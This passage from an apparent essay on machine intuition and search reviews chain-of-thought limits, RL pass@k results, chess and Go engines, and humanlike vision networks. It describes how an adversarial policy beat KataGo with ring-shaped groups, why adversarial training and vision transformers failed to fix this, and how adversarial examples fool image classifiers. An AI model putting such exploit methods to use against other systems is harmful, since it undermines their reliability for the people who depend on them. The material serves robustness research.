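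Reasoning step by step does not help with some questions. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* reports that its models did well on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, when they answered immediately, and that a chain of thought did not correct the remaining errors. If a question mostly tests knowledge, writing out steps won't supply a missing fact.

Reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models on tasks where psychologists had found that people do worse when they think aloud. In one, participants see strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar and judge whether new strings follow it too. On this task, the reasoning model o1-preview was 36 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. The two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap, but chains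 of thought also made other models less accurate. Reasoning didn't hurt the models on some of the other tasks.

Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, varied how long each model reasoned. On simple counting questions padded with irrelevant numbers, some models became less accurate when they reasoned longer, apparently because they tried to use those numbers.

Ding and colleagues cite a similar finding in people, a 1991 study by Wilson and Schooler in which those who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with experts than those who did not. These cases are the best support in this area for intuition as a distinct capability. In the grammar task, the model has learned a pattern from examples that it can't easily put into words, and the rules it writes down are worse than the impression they replace. This fits Polanyi's claim that we know more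 than we can tell. But the tasks were chosen because deliberation was likely to hurt performance, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### Does training on reasoning create new ability?

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that reached the right answer more probable. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether this teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it choose good solutions that it could already produce. Their paper has the title *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*

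They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

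| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model does almost three times as well as the untrained model when each gets one attempt, but the untrained model is ahead by the time each gets ten. Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They concluded that the training they studied made good solutions more likely but did not add new ones, and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

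Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that a model given many attempts can be right by luck. A model that guesses a whole number from 1 to 100 has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. They therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts each model had. In another reply, *ProRL* (2025) trained a model for much longer on more varied tasks and reported that it solved problems its starting model never solved in any of its attempts.

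Pass@k also becomes less informative as k grows. A language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write almost any proof. In that sense the model always had the ability, just as a search of every line in chess would always find the best move. But that ability is useful only if someone can make enough attempts and recognize the right one. Making 256 attempts may be reasonable when a program can check the proofs, but a patient asking about a symptom gets one answer and can't tell whether it is good.

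Results from chess give a reason to expect what Yue and colleagues found over short training runs. When Miłosz and colleagues trained Chessformer on its own games, it corrected none of the mistakes where it had given the right move a probability below 5%. A language model that almost never produces a good solution likewise has almost nothing to learn from. But if the model used to need 50 attempts to find a solution, training can teach it to find that solution on the first. This is stored search in a fairly literal sense, since the model's own attempts were the search.

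Training can take the model further, because each round changes what the model is likely to try next. A line of reasoning that was very unlikely at the start can become likely enough for the model to try once it reliably gets the first few steps right. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in this way, though tree search helped it find good moves that its network rated as unlikely.

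## When a network misjudges a position, does more search fix it?

Tree search corrects many of a network's mistakes. Leela's search, for example, finds most of the winning sacrifices that the network's last layers override. If intuition were only a shallow search, a deeper search should correct any misjudgment with an amount of computation that a fast computer can handle. The best test is a position that a strong program reliably gets wrong.

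Researchers have closely studied one such failure in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned from self-play much as AlphaGo Zero did. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

### A ring of stones

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling every empty point next to it. A surrounded group is usually safe only if it encloses two separate empty spaces, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

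The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones. KataGo's stones form a ring around the group, and the attacker then surrounds the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the ring, when it is too late to save the game.

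The attacker loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. It learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using KataGo's network to predict that copy's replies. Its training took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

People can use the same method. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

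Beating KataGo through ordinary play is much harder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game of a match against it and won the second by 4½ points after starting with two extra stones. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) values that head start at about 17 points and describes how Shin used the opening to leave KataGo less room to catch up. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that Shin also won the deciding game, by 11½ points. The versions and time limits differed from those in Pelrine's games, but a player who knew the flaw could beat KataGo after giving it nine stones, while Shin lost a game even with a two-stone head start.

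### What more search does for KataGo

Wang and colleagues let KataGo search more and more while the attacker stayed at 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Ten million take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

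More search helps, but very slowly. By the Elo formula, the attacker's lead shrinks from about 620 points at 4,096 simulations to about 160 at 10 million. KataGo therefore gains roughly 40 points each time the number of simulations doubles, whereas AlphaGo gained between 89 and 190 points when its search threads doubled. At this rate, KataGo would need about 160 million simulations and more than 16 hours per move to break even with an opponent that amateurs can beat. This extrapolation is rough because the last row covers only 50 games, so the attacker's true win rate there could be anywhere between about 58% and 84%.

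An earlier attack in the same paper failed once KataGo searched a little. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and KataGo passed. The attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the rules for computer play, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the attacker's stones, so it lost. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but none once KataGo used 32 or more simulations.

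The network was about equally confident in both cases. The difference is probably how far ahead the search had to look to reach a result that didn't depend on the network. After two passes, the rules give the exact score, so a two-ply search is enough to reveal the loss. A ring can take many moves to capture, and until then the search relies on the network's own estimates.

Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both at settings where even the best human players almost never win. People using the method by hand have beaten both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

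### Can training remove the weakness?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped beating the new networks when they used even a little search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against a KataGo trained on these positions and using 4,096 simulations, and 17.5% (7 of 40) when KataGo used 100,000.

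Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they trained KataGo against an attacker, then the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups.

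They then trained a new attacker against each defended program and measured its results against 65,536 simulations per move.

| Defence | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-written ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers won with rings that differed in size and in the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say these differences are subtle to a person and make the attack no harder to stop. The defended networks had learned to handle particular rings without learning what the rings have in common.

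The transformer result counts against the explanation based on convolutional networks, though a much deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause instead. A program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. If neither side treats a ring as vulnerable, neither attacks it, and the game results never correct the mistake. Go is perfectly predictable in the sense that Kahneman and Klein require, but KataGo had not had the chance to learn this pattern.

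Training made search more effective. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round network when the network used 512 simulations, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The original KataGo lost almost every game with 4,096 simulations. A partly corrected network may judge enough of the later positions properly for search to correct its remaining mistakes. But the strongest attacker still won 42% of games against 16 times as much search.

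The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the tests don't show whether the version Shin played still has the weakness. Two older failures have simpler fixes. A rule that stops KataGo from passing too early completely defeats the passing attack. For ladders, KataGo receives a map of the stones that a ladder could capture, so it doesn't have to work them out from the board.

### Leela against perfect endgame tables

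Researchers can learn little about how often search fails from a deliberately chosen weakness. They need a large set of positions with known answers. Endgame tables provide one, because they list the exact result of every chess position with a small number of pieces. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021) used them to check Leela's moves with and without search. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

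The test included a strong Leela network and a weak one from very early in training. Haque's results for six types of four-piece endgame cover 20.6 million positions in total.

| Simulations per move | Mistakes, weak network | Mistakes, strong network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,061,880 | 47,581 |
| 400 | 171,936 | 714 |
| 800 | 115,659 | 249 |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 89 |

Here search works as the interchangeability hypothesis predicts. The strong network makes very few mistakes alone, and 1,600 simulations cut them by a factor of about 530. The same search cuts the weak network's mistakes by a factor of 26, but it still makes more than the strong network does with no search. At least in these endgames, search helps more when the network's judgment is already good.

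Haque also sampled a harder endgame, in which a king, queen and rook face a king and queen. The strong network got 1.86% of the moves wrong without search and 0.028% with 1,600 simulations. Without search, errors were most common when few positions were the same distance from the end of the game, even if the win was close. This pattern disappeared when Leela searched.

In a few positions, search replaced a correct move with a wrong one. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions where the strong network chose a correct move without search but a wrong one at all three levels of search. That is about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 simulations. The harder endgame had 27 such positions.

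More search can lead a network away from a good move when its policy and value outputs disagree. The policy strongly influences the early search, but as the visits add up, the average value of the positions reached matters more. If those values are wrong, the search drifts away from a good first choice. In one position, Leela selected the right move for the first 36 simulations, then selected drawing moves until it had run 80,187, when it switched to a winning move.

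In another example, more search corrects the error because it reaches a position that the network can judge correctly. White and Black each have a king and a pawn, and White wins by advancing the pawn at once. Both sides then promote to a queen, and White wins Black's queen with a check. The network rates the early positions in this line as close to a draw, but after the check, 15 plies from the start, it rates the position as almost certainly won. The search reaches such positions after about 2,200 simulations and settles on the pawn move by 2,700.

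### Errors that do not average out

A tree search combines many estimates, so it can cancel errors that point in different directions. It can't cancel an error that all the estimates share. For a simple average of n estimates, each with a typical error of s, the typical error of the average is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n),

where r is the correlation between any two errors. Suppose s is 0.4 on the scale from −1 to +1. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and averaging 100 estimates reduces the error to 0.04. If r is 0.25, 100 estimates reduce it only to about 0.2, and a million do hardly any better.

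Although tree search does more than take an average, since it also steers towards better moves and sometimes reaches the end of the game, the formula describes KataGo's problem with rings fairly well. Nearly every position in the search contains the same ring, so whatever makes the network misjudge the first position also affects the rest. Wang and colleagues found some direct evidence of this. They compared a ring with an almost identical position where changing one stone had broken the ring. The network's activations were similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few groups of activations differed sharply. Training on rings changed the same groups.

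Fortresses in chess cause a similar problem for search-based programs, because the stronger side keeps its material advantage however long the pieces move back and forth. Stockfish doesn't average its evaluations, but if it scores every position it can reach as winning, it also scores the current position as winning. In the fortress that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Stockfish still gave the stronger side a seven-pawn advantage after a long search. A three-pawn advantage usually corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%.

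In another example from Monroe and Chalmers, Leela trapped Stockfish's rook behind pawns. Their network ranked the trapping move first, with a probability of 37%. When they removed the white pawn that made the trap possible, the probability fell below 5%, so the network was evidently responding to the trap itself. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions at that point, but its evaluation didn't turn negative until several moves later. In both examples, a single forward pass judged the position better than a very large search did, though the network had learned from games in which both sides searched.

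The physicist Roger Penrose's institute published an extreme case in 2017. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. But the pawns shut in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move only on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares, which a person can see without calculating far ahead. Chess programs of the time scored the position as winning for Black. To find the draw through the rules alone, a search would have to look 100 plies ahead, to the point where each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A program playing White can still draw despite its wrong evaluation, because it scores moving the king back and forth as the least bad option.

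Engines overcome a blockade when the winning plan leads to a change their evaluation can detect. A fortress never produces such a change. In the CSIRO article's pawn-wall ending, the reader's engine probably raised its estimate because the king's walk ends by winning material or promoting a pawn.

### When the search looks elsewhere

Search can also fail because it explores the right move too little. In principle, AlphaZero's search eventually tries every legal move, because the exploration bonus for a neglected move grows as the search continues, but the search may end long before it has explored the right move enough.

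*Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2022) tested this with Plaskett's puzzle, a composed endgame in which White forces checkmate in 15 moves. The grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, and only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White is behind in material and has to sacrifice a bishop on the third move. Later in the main line, Black turns two pawns into knights instead of queens.

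Leela failed to solve a corrected version of the puzzle after searching 60 million positions. Its policy gave the right first move a probability of 7.4%, but its estimates after this move were poor, and it spent only 0.36% of the search there, or about 216,000 positions. It spent 92% on a knight capture that it gave only a 3% chance of winning. The policy had rated the capture more highly, and Leela also searches for ways to prolong the game when every move seems to lose.

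When Maharaj and colleagues played the first move for Leela, it found the mate after searching about 5.5 million positions. If Leela had kept giving that move 0.36% of its search, it would have needed about 1.5 billion positions in total to find the mate. The network could guide the search to the mate once the first move was played, but before that it directed almost all of the search to other moves.

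Stockfish 14 did solve the puzzle, after examining almost 1.9 billion positions. It too was slow to find the first move, a bishop sacrifice, because the move looks unpromising and Stockfish searches such moves less deeply. The mate is 29 plies deep, but Stockfish didn't find it until its official search depth reached about 40. After the first move, it needed around 500 million positions, nearly a hundred times as many as Leela.

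At least one chess engine can therefore now solve this puzzle. Stockfish did so with a broad search, but Leela's selective, network-guided search failed, even though Maharaj and colleagues estimate that Leela had 34 times as much computing power relative to Stockfish as it would get in a tournament. The test used a single Leela network from several years ago, and newer networks may direct the search better.

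### Do human experts make the same mistakes?

People also search in the wrong place when a familiar idea comes to mind. The psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position with both a well-known five-move mating pattern and a less familiar mate in three. Players who had found the familiar solution said they were looking for a better one, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the first. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar pattern no longer worked, players found the shorter mate much more easily. Grandmasters were less prone to the problem.

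This resembles Leela's failure on Plaskett's puzzle. In both cases, a quick first impression directs the search, and extra time is spent on the same line. The players could presumably have recognized the mate in three if shown its first move, just as Leela found its mate once it was given a start. But the players got stuck because they already had a good solution, while Leela got stuck because it rated all its moves as losing.

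KataGo's problem with rings is harder to compare with human errors, because KataGo misjudges the position even when the ring is complete and under attack. People can also make errors of judgment that calculation doesn't correct. Maharaj and colleagues observe that people often calculate too optimistically because they remember similar positions that turned out well.

People and these networks differ most clearly in how they recover from such a mistake. Tseng and colleagues say that a person can easily teach a novice a defense against the rings that works for all the variations. Their nine-round network played 18% of its games in each training round against an attacker that used rings, but it still lost to the next variation.

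## Do systems that process information like humans generalize better?

KataGo loses to an attack that human amateurs can beat, which suggests that it fails because it processes the board differently from people. If so, a system that processes information more like people do should generalize better to new cases. The Dreyfus brothers predicted something similar in 1988.

To test this, researchers need to measure how humanlike a system is separately from how well it generalizes. Most of the evidence comes from networks that recognize objects in photographs, because psychologists have collected millions of human judgments about such photographs.

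### Three ways to be humanlike

A system can resemble people by making the same choices, for example by playing the moves that human players play. But when both are usually right, their agreement is little evidence that they process information alike. If a person and a network each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, they agree on at least 80% of them, even if they never get the same question wrong.

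A system can also make the same errors. Researchers often measure this with

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two observers agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a network each recognize 80% of a set of pictures. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. A score of 1 means that they always fail together, and 0 means that they do so no more often than chance predicts.

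Finally, a system can resemble people in which things it treats as similar, which researchers call representational alignment. A common test is to pick the odd one out of three pictures. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision networks pick the cat because of superficial features such as the colour and texture of the background.

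A network can be humanlike by one measure and not by another. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) tested an image classifier called ViT-L on odd-one-out questions. When two of the three pictures came from the same category, it agreed with most people 93.7% of the time. When all three came from different categories, it agreed 35.5% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. ViT-L therefore divides objects into categories much as people do, but its judgments of how those categories are related barely match theirs.

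A system's errors can also become more humanlike while its methods become less so. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that as vision networks became more accurate, their patterns of errors grew more like people's, but the most accurate networks rely on parts of the picture increasingly different from those people use.

### Learning from a few examples

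Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out when a humanlike sense of similarity should help a system learn. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object only through comparisons, such as "it is more like a cup than a spoon". If the student's sense of similarity matches the teacher's, each comparison provides one bit of information about the object. If the student would give the opposite answer to a fraction ε of the comparisons, each one provides only

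C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits, and the number of comparisons the student needs is proportional to 1/C.

With 10% disagreement, the student needs 1.9 times as many comparisons as a perfectly matched student. With 40%, it needs 34 times as many, and with 50% it learns nothing. If the disagreement rate is known, a student that disagrees 90% of the time can reverse every answer, so it also needs only 1.9 times as many comparisons. The theory predicts a U-shaped relationship, with the best learning at very high and very low alignment.

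Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. All the networks had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The researchers then tested the networks on less familiar kinds of pictures.

| Test pictures | Five most aligned networks | Five closest to average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks (ImageNet-A) | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
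| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The order was the same when the networks had to learn new categories from a few examples of each. Highly aligned networks did best, and moderately aligned networks did worst.

The results do form a U, but the theory probably doesn't explain its left side. In the theory, a student with very low alignment does well because it disagrees with the teacher most of the time. In the experiment, "least aligned" means only that a network scored lower than the others. A network whose similarity judgments were unrelated to ours would still agree with us on half of such comparisons, and according to the theory, it should be the worst learner. Poorly aligned networks seem to be more like this than like a network that disagrees with us most of the time. For example, the least aligned network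 that Muttenthaler and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.04 with human similarity judgments in one data set, and none of their networks had a negative correlation.

The left side of the U may instead come from particular families of network. Sucholutsky and Griffiths mention that all the BEiT networks had very low alignment but learned well from few examples. Four of the 491 networks were BEiTs, enough to make up most of a group of five. These networks show that a system can generalize well without humanlike representations.

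The relationship is also modest. Alignment predicted about 20% of the variance in how well networks learned from one example per category. On the three sets of unfamiliar pictures, it accounted for only about 3% to 6% of the variance left after correcting for ImageNet accuracy. It predicted less when the new task used pictures of clothing, and even less with handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used for the similarity judgments.

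A correlation across 491 networks can't show that alignment causes good generalization, because the networks differ in many other ways. For example, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that training on a larger version of ImageNet made networks both more aligned and better at learning from few examples. To find out whether alignment itself helps, researchers have to take one network and make it more humanlike.

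### Making one network more humanlike

Muttenthaler and colleagues (*Nature*, November 2025) trained several vision networks to judge images more as people do. They started with SigLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text, and adjusted its output to fit 4.7 million human odd-one-out judgments. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the 66.7% maximum set by how much people disagree with each other. They then used the adjusted network to answer 10 million odd-one-out questions about ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce its answers.

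In a control, the teacher was the original SigLIP, without the human judgments. The table shows how often four of the student networks agreed with most people when all three pictures came from different categories.

| Network | Before training | After control training | After humanlike training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (small image classifier) | 40.1% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| ViT-L (large image classifier) | 35.5% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
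| DINOv2 (learned from unlabelled pictures) | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B (learned from pictures and text) | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

The networks also generalized better. Given one example of each new category, they improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and task. DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate at identifying pet breeds. On ImageNet-A, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average and by 9.5 at most. Every network improved on BREEDS, a set of tests that check, for example, whether a network that learned the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers can recognize poodles and German shepherds.

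But most of the improvement in learning from one example must have come from learning from a strong network rather than from the human judgments, because students of the original SigLIP improved almost as much. The human judgments added a small but consistent gain, with better results than the control in 80 of 110 combinations. This comparison covers only learning from one example, so it doesn't show how much the human judgments contributed on BREEDS or ImageNet-A. They may have mattered on BREEDS, because the teacher network also improved when it trained on the answers of its own adjusted version, and it had no stronger network to learn from.

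Better networks gained less from humanlike training. For the newer SigLIP2, it made little difference on several sets of altered or unusual pictures, and sometimes made the results worse. Other kinds of training can also matter much more. An ordinary classifier scored 15.2% on ImageNet-A after humanlike training, while a network of the same size trained on pictures and text scored 50%.

Training on human data can also make networks generalize worse. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained networks directly on the original human judgments, which covered only 1,854 pictures, the networks usually became worse at learning from one example because they overfit to those pictures.

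Whether humanlike systems generalize better also depends on who decides what counts as correct. In BREEDS, a poodle belongs with a Dalmatian because people classify both as dogs, so a network that shares our sense of similarity has an advantage. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect no such advantage in areas like protein folding and drug design, where a system has to match physical laws and human intuitions may not help.

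### More accurate but less humanlike

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) found that the better-performing recent vision networks were less humanlike, which suggests that good performance doesn't require humanlike processing. The study used nearly 200,000 pictures on which people had marked the parts that mattered for recognizing the object. For animals, these were often parts of the face. The researchers then worked out which pixels most affected the decisions of 84 networks.

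The most humanlike network, DenseNet121, reached only 38% of the agreement found between people. Agreement fell as accuracy rose beyond DenseNet121's. The most accurate network, ConvNext, classified 85.8% of pictures correctly but had an agreement score of 22%, the same as a network that classified 63% correctly.

Yet when Fel and colleagues trained individual networks to rely on the parts that people had marked, the networks became more humanlike without becoming less accurate. For one of them, a ViT, the agreement score rose from 28.7% to 72.6% and accuracy improved by 4%. Part of that improvement could come from other changes to its training. They checked that their training recipe alone made no difference for two of the four retrained networks, but the ViT was not one of those two.

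These results are compatible. Newer networks are larger and learn from more data, which lets them find useful patterns that people ignore. That would produce a negative correlation across networks even if human guidance helps each one. So a developer who wants a better network shouldn't simply choose the most humanlike one, but might still gain by adding human guidance to a strong one.

Linsley and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared networks with recordings from monkeys' brains. More accurate networks were better at predicting the activity of neurons involved in recognizing objects, but only up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, beyond which more accurate networks were worse at it. A network from 2023 that was better than people at classifying ImageNet pictures predicted the neurons' activity no better than a small network from 2019.

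High accuracy on ImageNet might only mean that networks have learned the quirks of that dataset. *LAION-C* (2025) tested this possibility with distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to networks trained on pictures from across the web. The best networks recognized the distorted objects better than people did. Their errors were not especially humanlike, as error consistency between people and the various networks ranged from 0 to 0.4. Becoming more humanlike was a reasonable sign of progress a few years earlier, when people far outperformed networks on distorted pictures, but it no longer is for the strongest networks.

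Humans may not share a single pattern for systems to match. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people made the same misclassifications as each other much less often once pictures were very heavily distorted.

### Features that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation of how a network can be accurate without being humanlike. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. They argued that these alterations exploit patterns that predict the right answer in ordinary pictures but are easy to disturb and mean nothing to people.

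*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts an experiment in which researchers altered pictures so that a network would misclassify them, then labelled each picture with the network's wrong answer. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures alone. The labels would seem absurd to a person, but the new network was good at classifying ordinary photographs it had never seen, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations had added. When the researchers instead removed such patterns from the training pictures, networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

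This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some of them exploit blind spots in one particular network rather than real patterns in the data. Some adversarial pictures are also meaningful to people. In another experiment, people guessed which label a computer would give to such pictures, and their accuracy was well above chance for most of them.

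Whether an unhumanlike pattern helps on new cases depends on how those cases differ from the training examples. Suppose shape identifies an animal correctly 90% of the time and a faint texture does so 95% of the time. A network that relies on the texture does better on new photographs from the same source. If a different camera blurs the texture, the network may do no better than guessing, while a person who relies on shape is still right 90% of the time. The Dreyfus brothers' story about the tanks describes a failure of this kind. But if the camera distorted shapes and left textures alone, the network would do better than the person.

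### Playing like a human

In Go, the network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games predicted professional moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. The games between the two systems also test generalization to some extent, because AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games and its opponent had learned from them.

This is probably because professionals sometimes make mistakes, and a network that predicts their moves well also predicts those mistakes, which don't help it win. The comparison doesn't show how either network would handle positions unlike those in its training, such as the rings that defeat KataGo.

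The chess network Maia has the opposite aim from AlphaGo Zero. According to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), it was built to match what people do at different levels of skill. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes it as a customized version of AlphaZero that learned from human games. Maia predicts human moves much better than ordinary engines do, and its developers extended their methods to predicting when a person will blunder. A good imitation of a club player has to play a club player's bad moves, so Maia can become more humanlike by becoming weaker. This could help a teacher predict a student's mistakes, but being more humanlike is no reason to expect better judgment in new positions.

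### Language models that make human mistakes

Language models can also make humanlike mistakes on new problems. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied errors on Chollet's puzzles. In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For each wrong answer, they had a language model edit a program for the correct rule until the program produced that answer. If a small edit was enough, they treated the edited program as a guess at the rule the solver had followed.

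This method reproduced about half of the wrong answers from more than 1,700 people and about half of those from openly available reasoning models. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to select the least common object, but a person's answer matched a program that selected the rightmost one. That rule works for the first two examples but not the third. About 21% of the human errors that the method could reproduce matched a rule that explained only some of the examples.

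Human errors also tended to follow simpler rules than the correct one. On puzzles for which people had written correct programs, the programs that reproduced errors were 19% shorter on average than the correct ones. The editing method tends to shorten programs, but programs edited as a control to reproduce correct answers were only 5% shorter. The reasoning models made the same types of mistakes as people, and how much the models reasoned predicted how strongly they showed these tendencies.

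Because the method looks only for rules close to the correct one, it can miss stranger mistakes, and half of the errors remain unexplained. Still, the results show that humanlike reasoning does not protect against failure on new problems. People and models often fail because they settle for a simple rule that explains part of the evidence. In 1.7% of the human errors that the method reproduced, the rule explained every example but gave a different answer from the official one on the test grid. As the Dreyfus brothers pointed out, more than one pattern fits a finite set of examples.

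People and models can make similar kinds of error but find different things hard. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested both on changing the form of invented words in four languages. In English, both sometimes gave the plural of "sungus" as "sungi", by analogy with "fungi". But English was the hardest of the four languages for people, while Catalan was the hardest for the models. A language's number of speakers predicted the models' accuracy better than its grammatical complexity did, perhaps because larger communities produce more text to train on. A model's training data may therefore be more useful for predicting where it will fail than how humanlike its errors are.

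Neither study ranked language models by how humanlike they are and then checked which ones failed on new tasks, as Sucholutsky and Griffiths did with vision networks. A third study is closer to a direct test because it examines a network whose developers, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, had reported humanlike generalization. They had trained it to learn small invented languages from a few examples and combine the words in new ways. In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot account for this ability, which they called systematicity. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".

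*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) tested Lake and Baroni's network on the original language and on languages with slightly different rules, and found several kinds of failure. Even small changes to the mix of languages used in training could produce networks that did not generalize systematically at all. The network's humanlike answers in the original tests were therefore a poor predictor of how it would handle a slightly different language.

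## Have claims of missing intuition predicted what AI cannot do?

People who say that machines lack intuition often predict that AI will fail at particular tasks, such as Go, unfamiliar puzzles or famous mathematical problems. They argue that these tasks need a kind of judgment that computers don't have. If a machine succeeds, either the task didn't need intuition or the machine had it, and the success alone doesn't show which.

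After Deep Blue's victory, many commentators decided that chess could be won without judgment. A critic can say the same about any task after AI succeeds at it, but then the claim that AI lacks intuition predicts nothing. Forecasts are most useful when they specify a task and a date.

### Go before AlphaGo

In 1997, soon after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed ten years when *Wired* asked him. Nielsen mentions that ten years was a common expectation before AlphaGo. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, 19 years after Hut's forecast and two years after Coulom's.

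The sceptics were right that Go needed good judgment as well as search, but they overestimated how long machines would take to learn it. According to Nielsen, programs that simulated games at random had improved since 2006 but still fell far short of the best human players, so a strong intuitive sense of the board seemed essential. AlphaGo's results support this, because the program was much weaker without its two networks.

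Optimists have also been badly wrong, as when Simon's ten-year forecast for chess took forty years to come true. People retell failed predictions more often than successful ones, so a few famous cases can't show how reliable sceptics are in general.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

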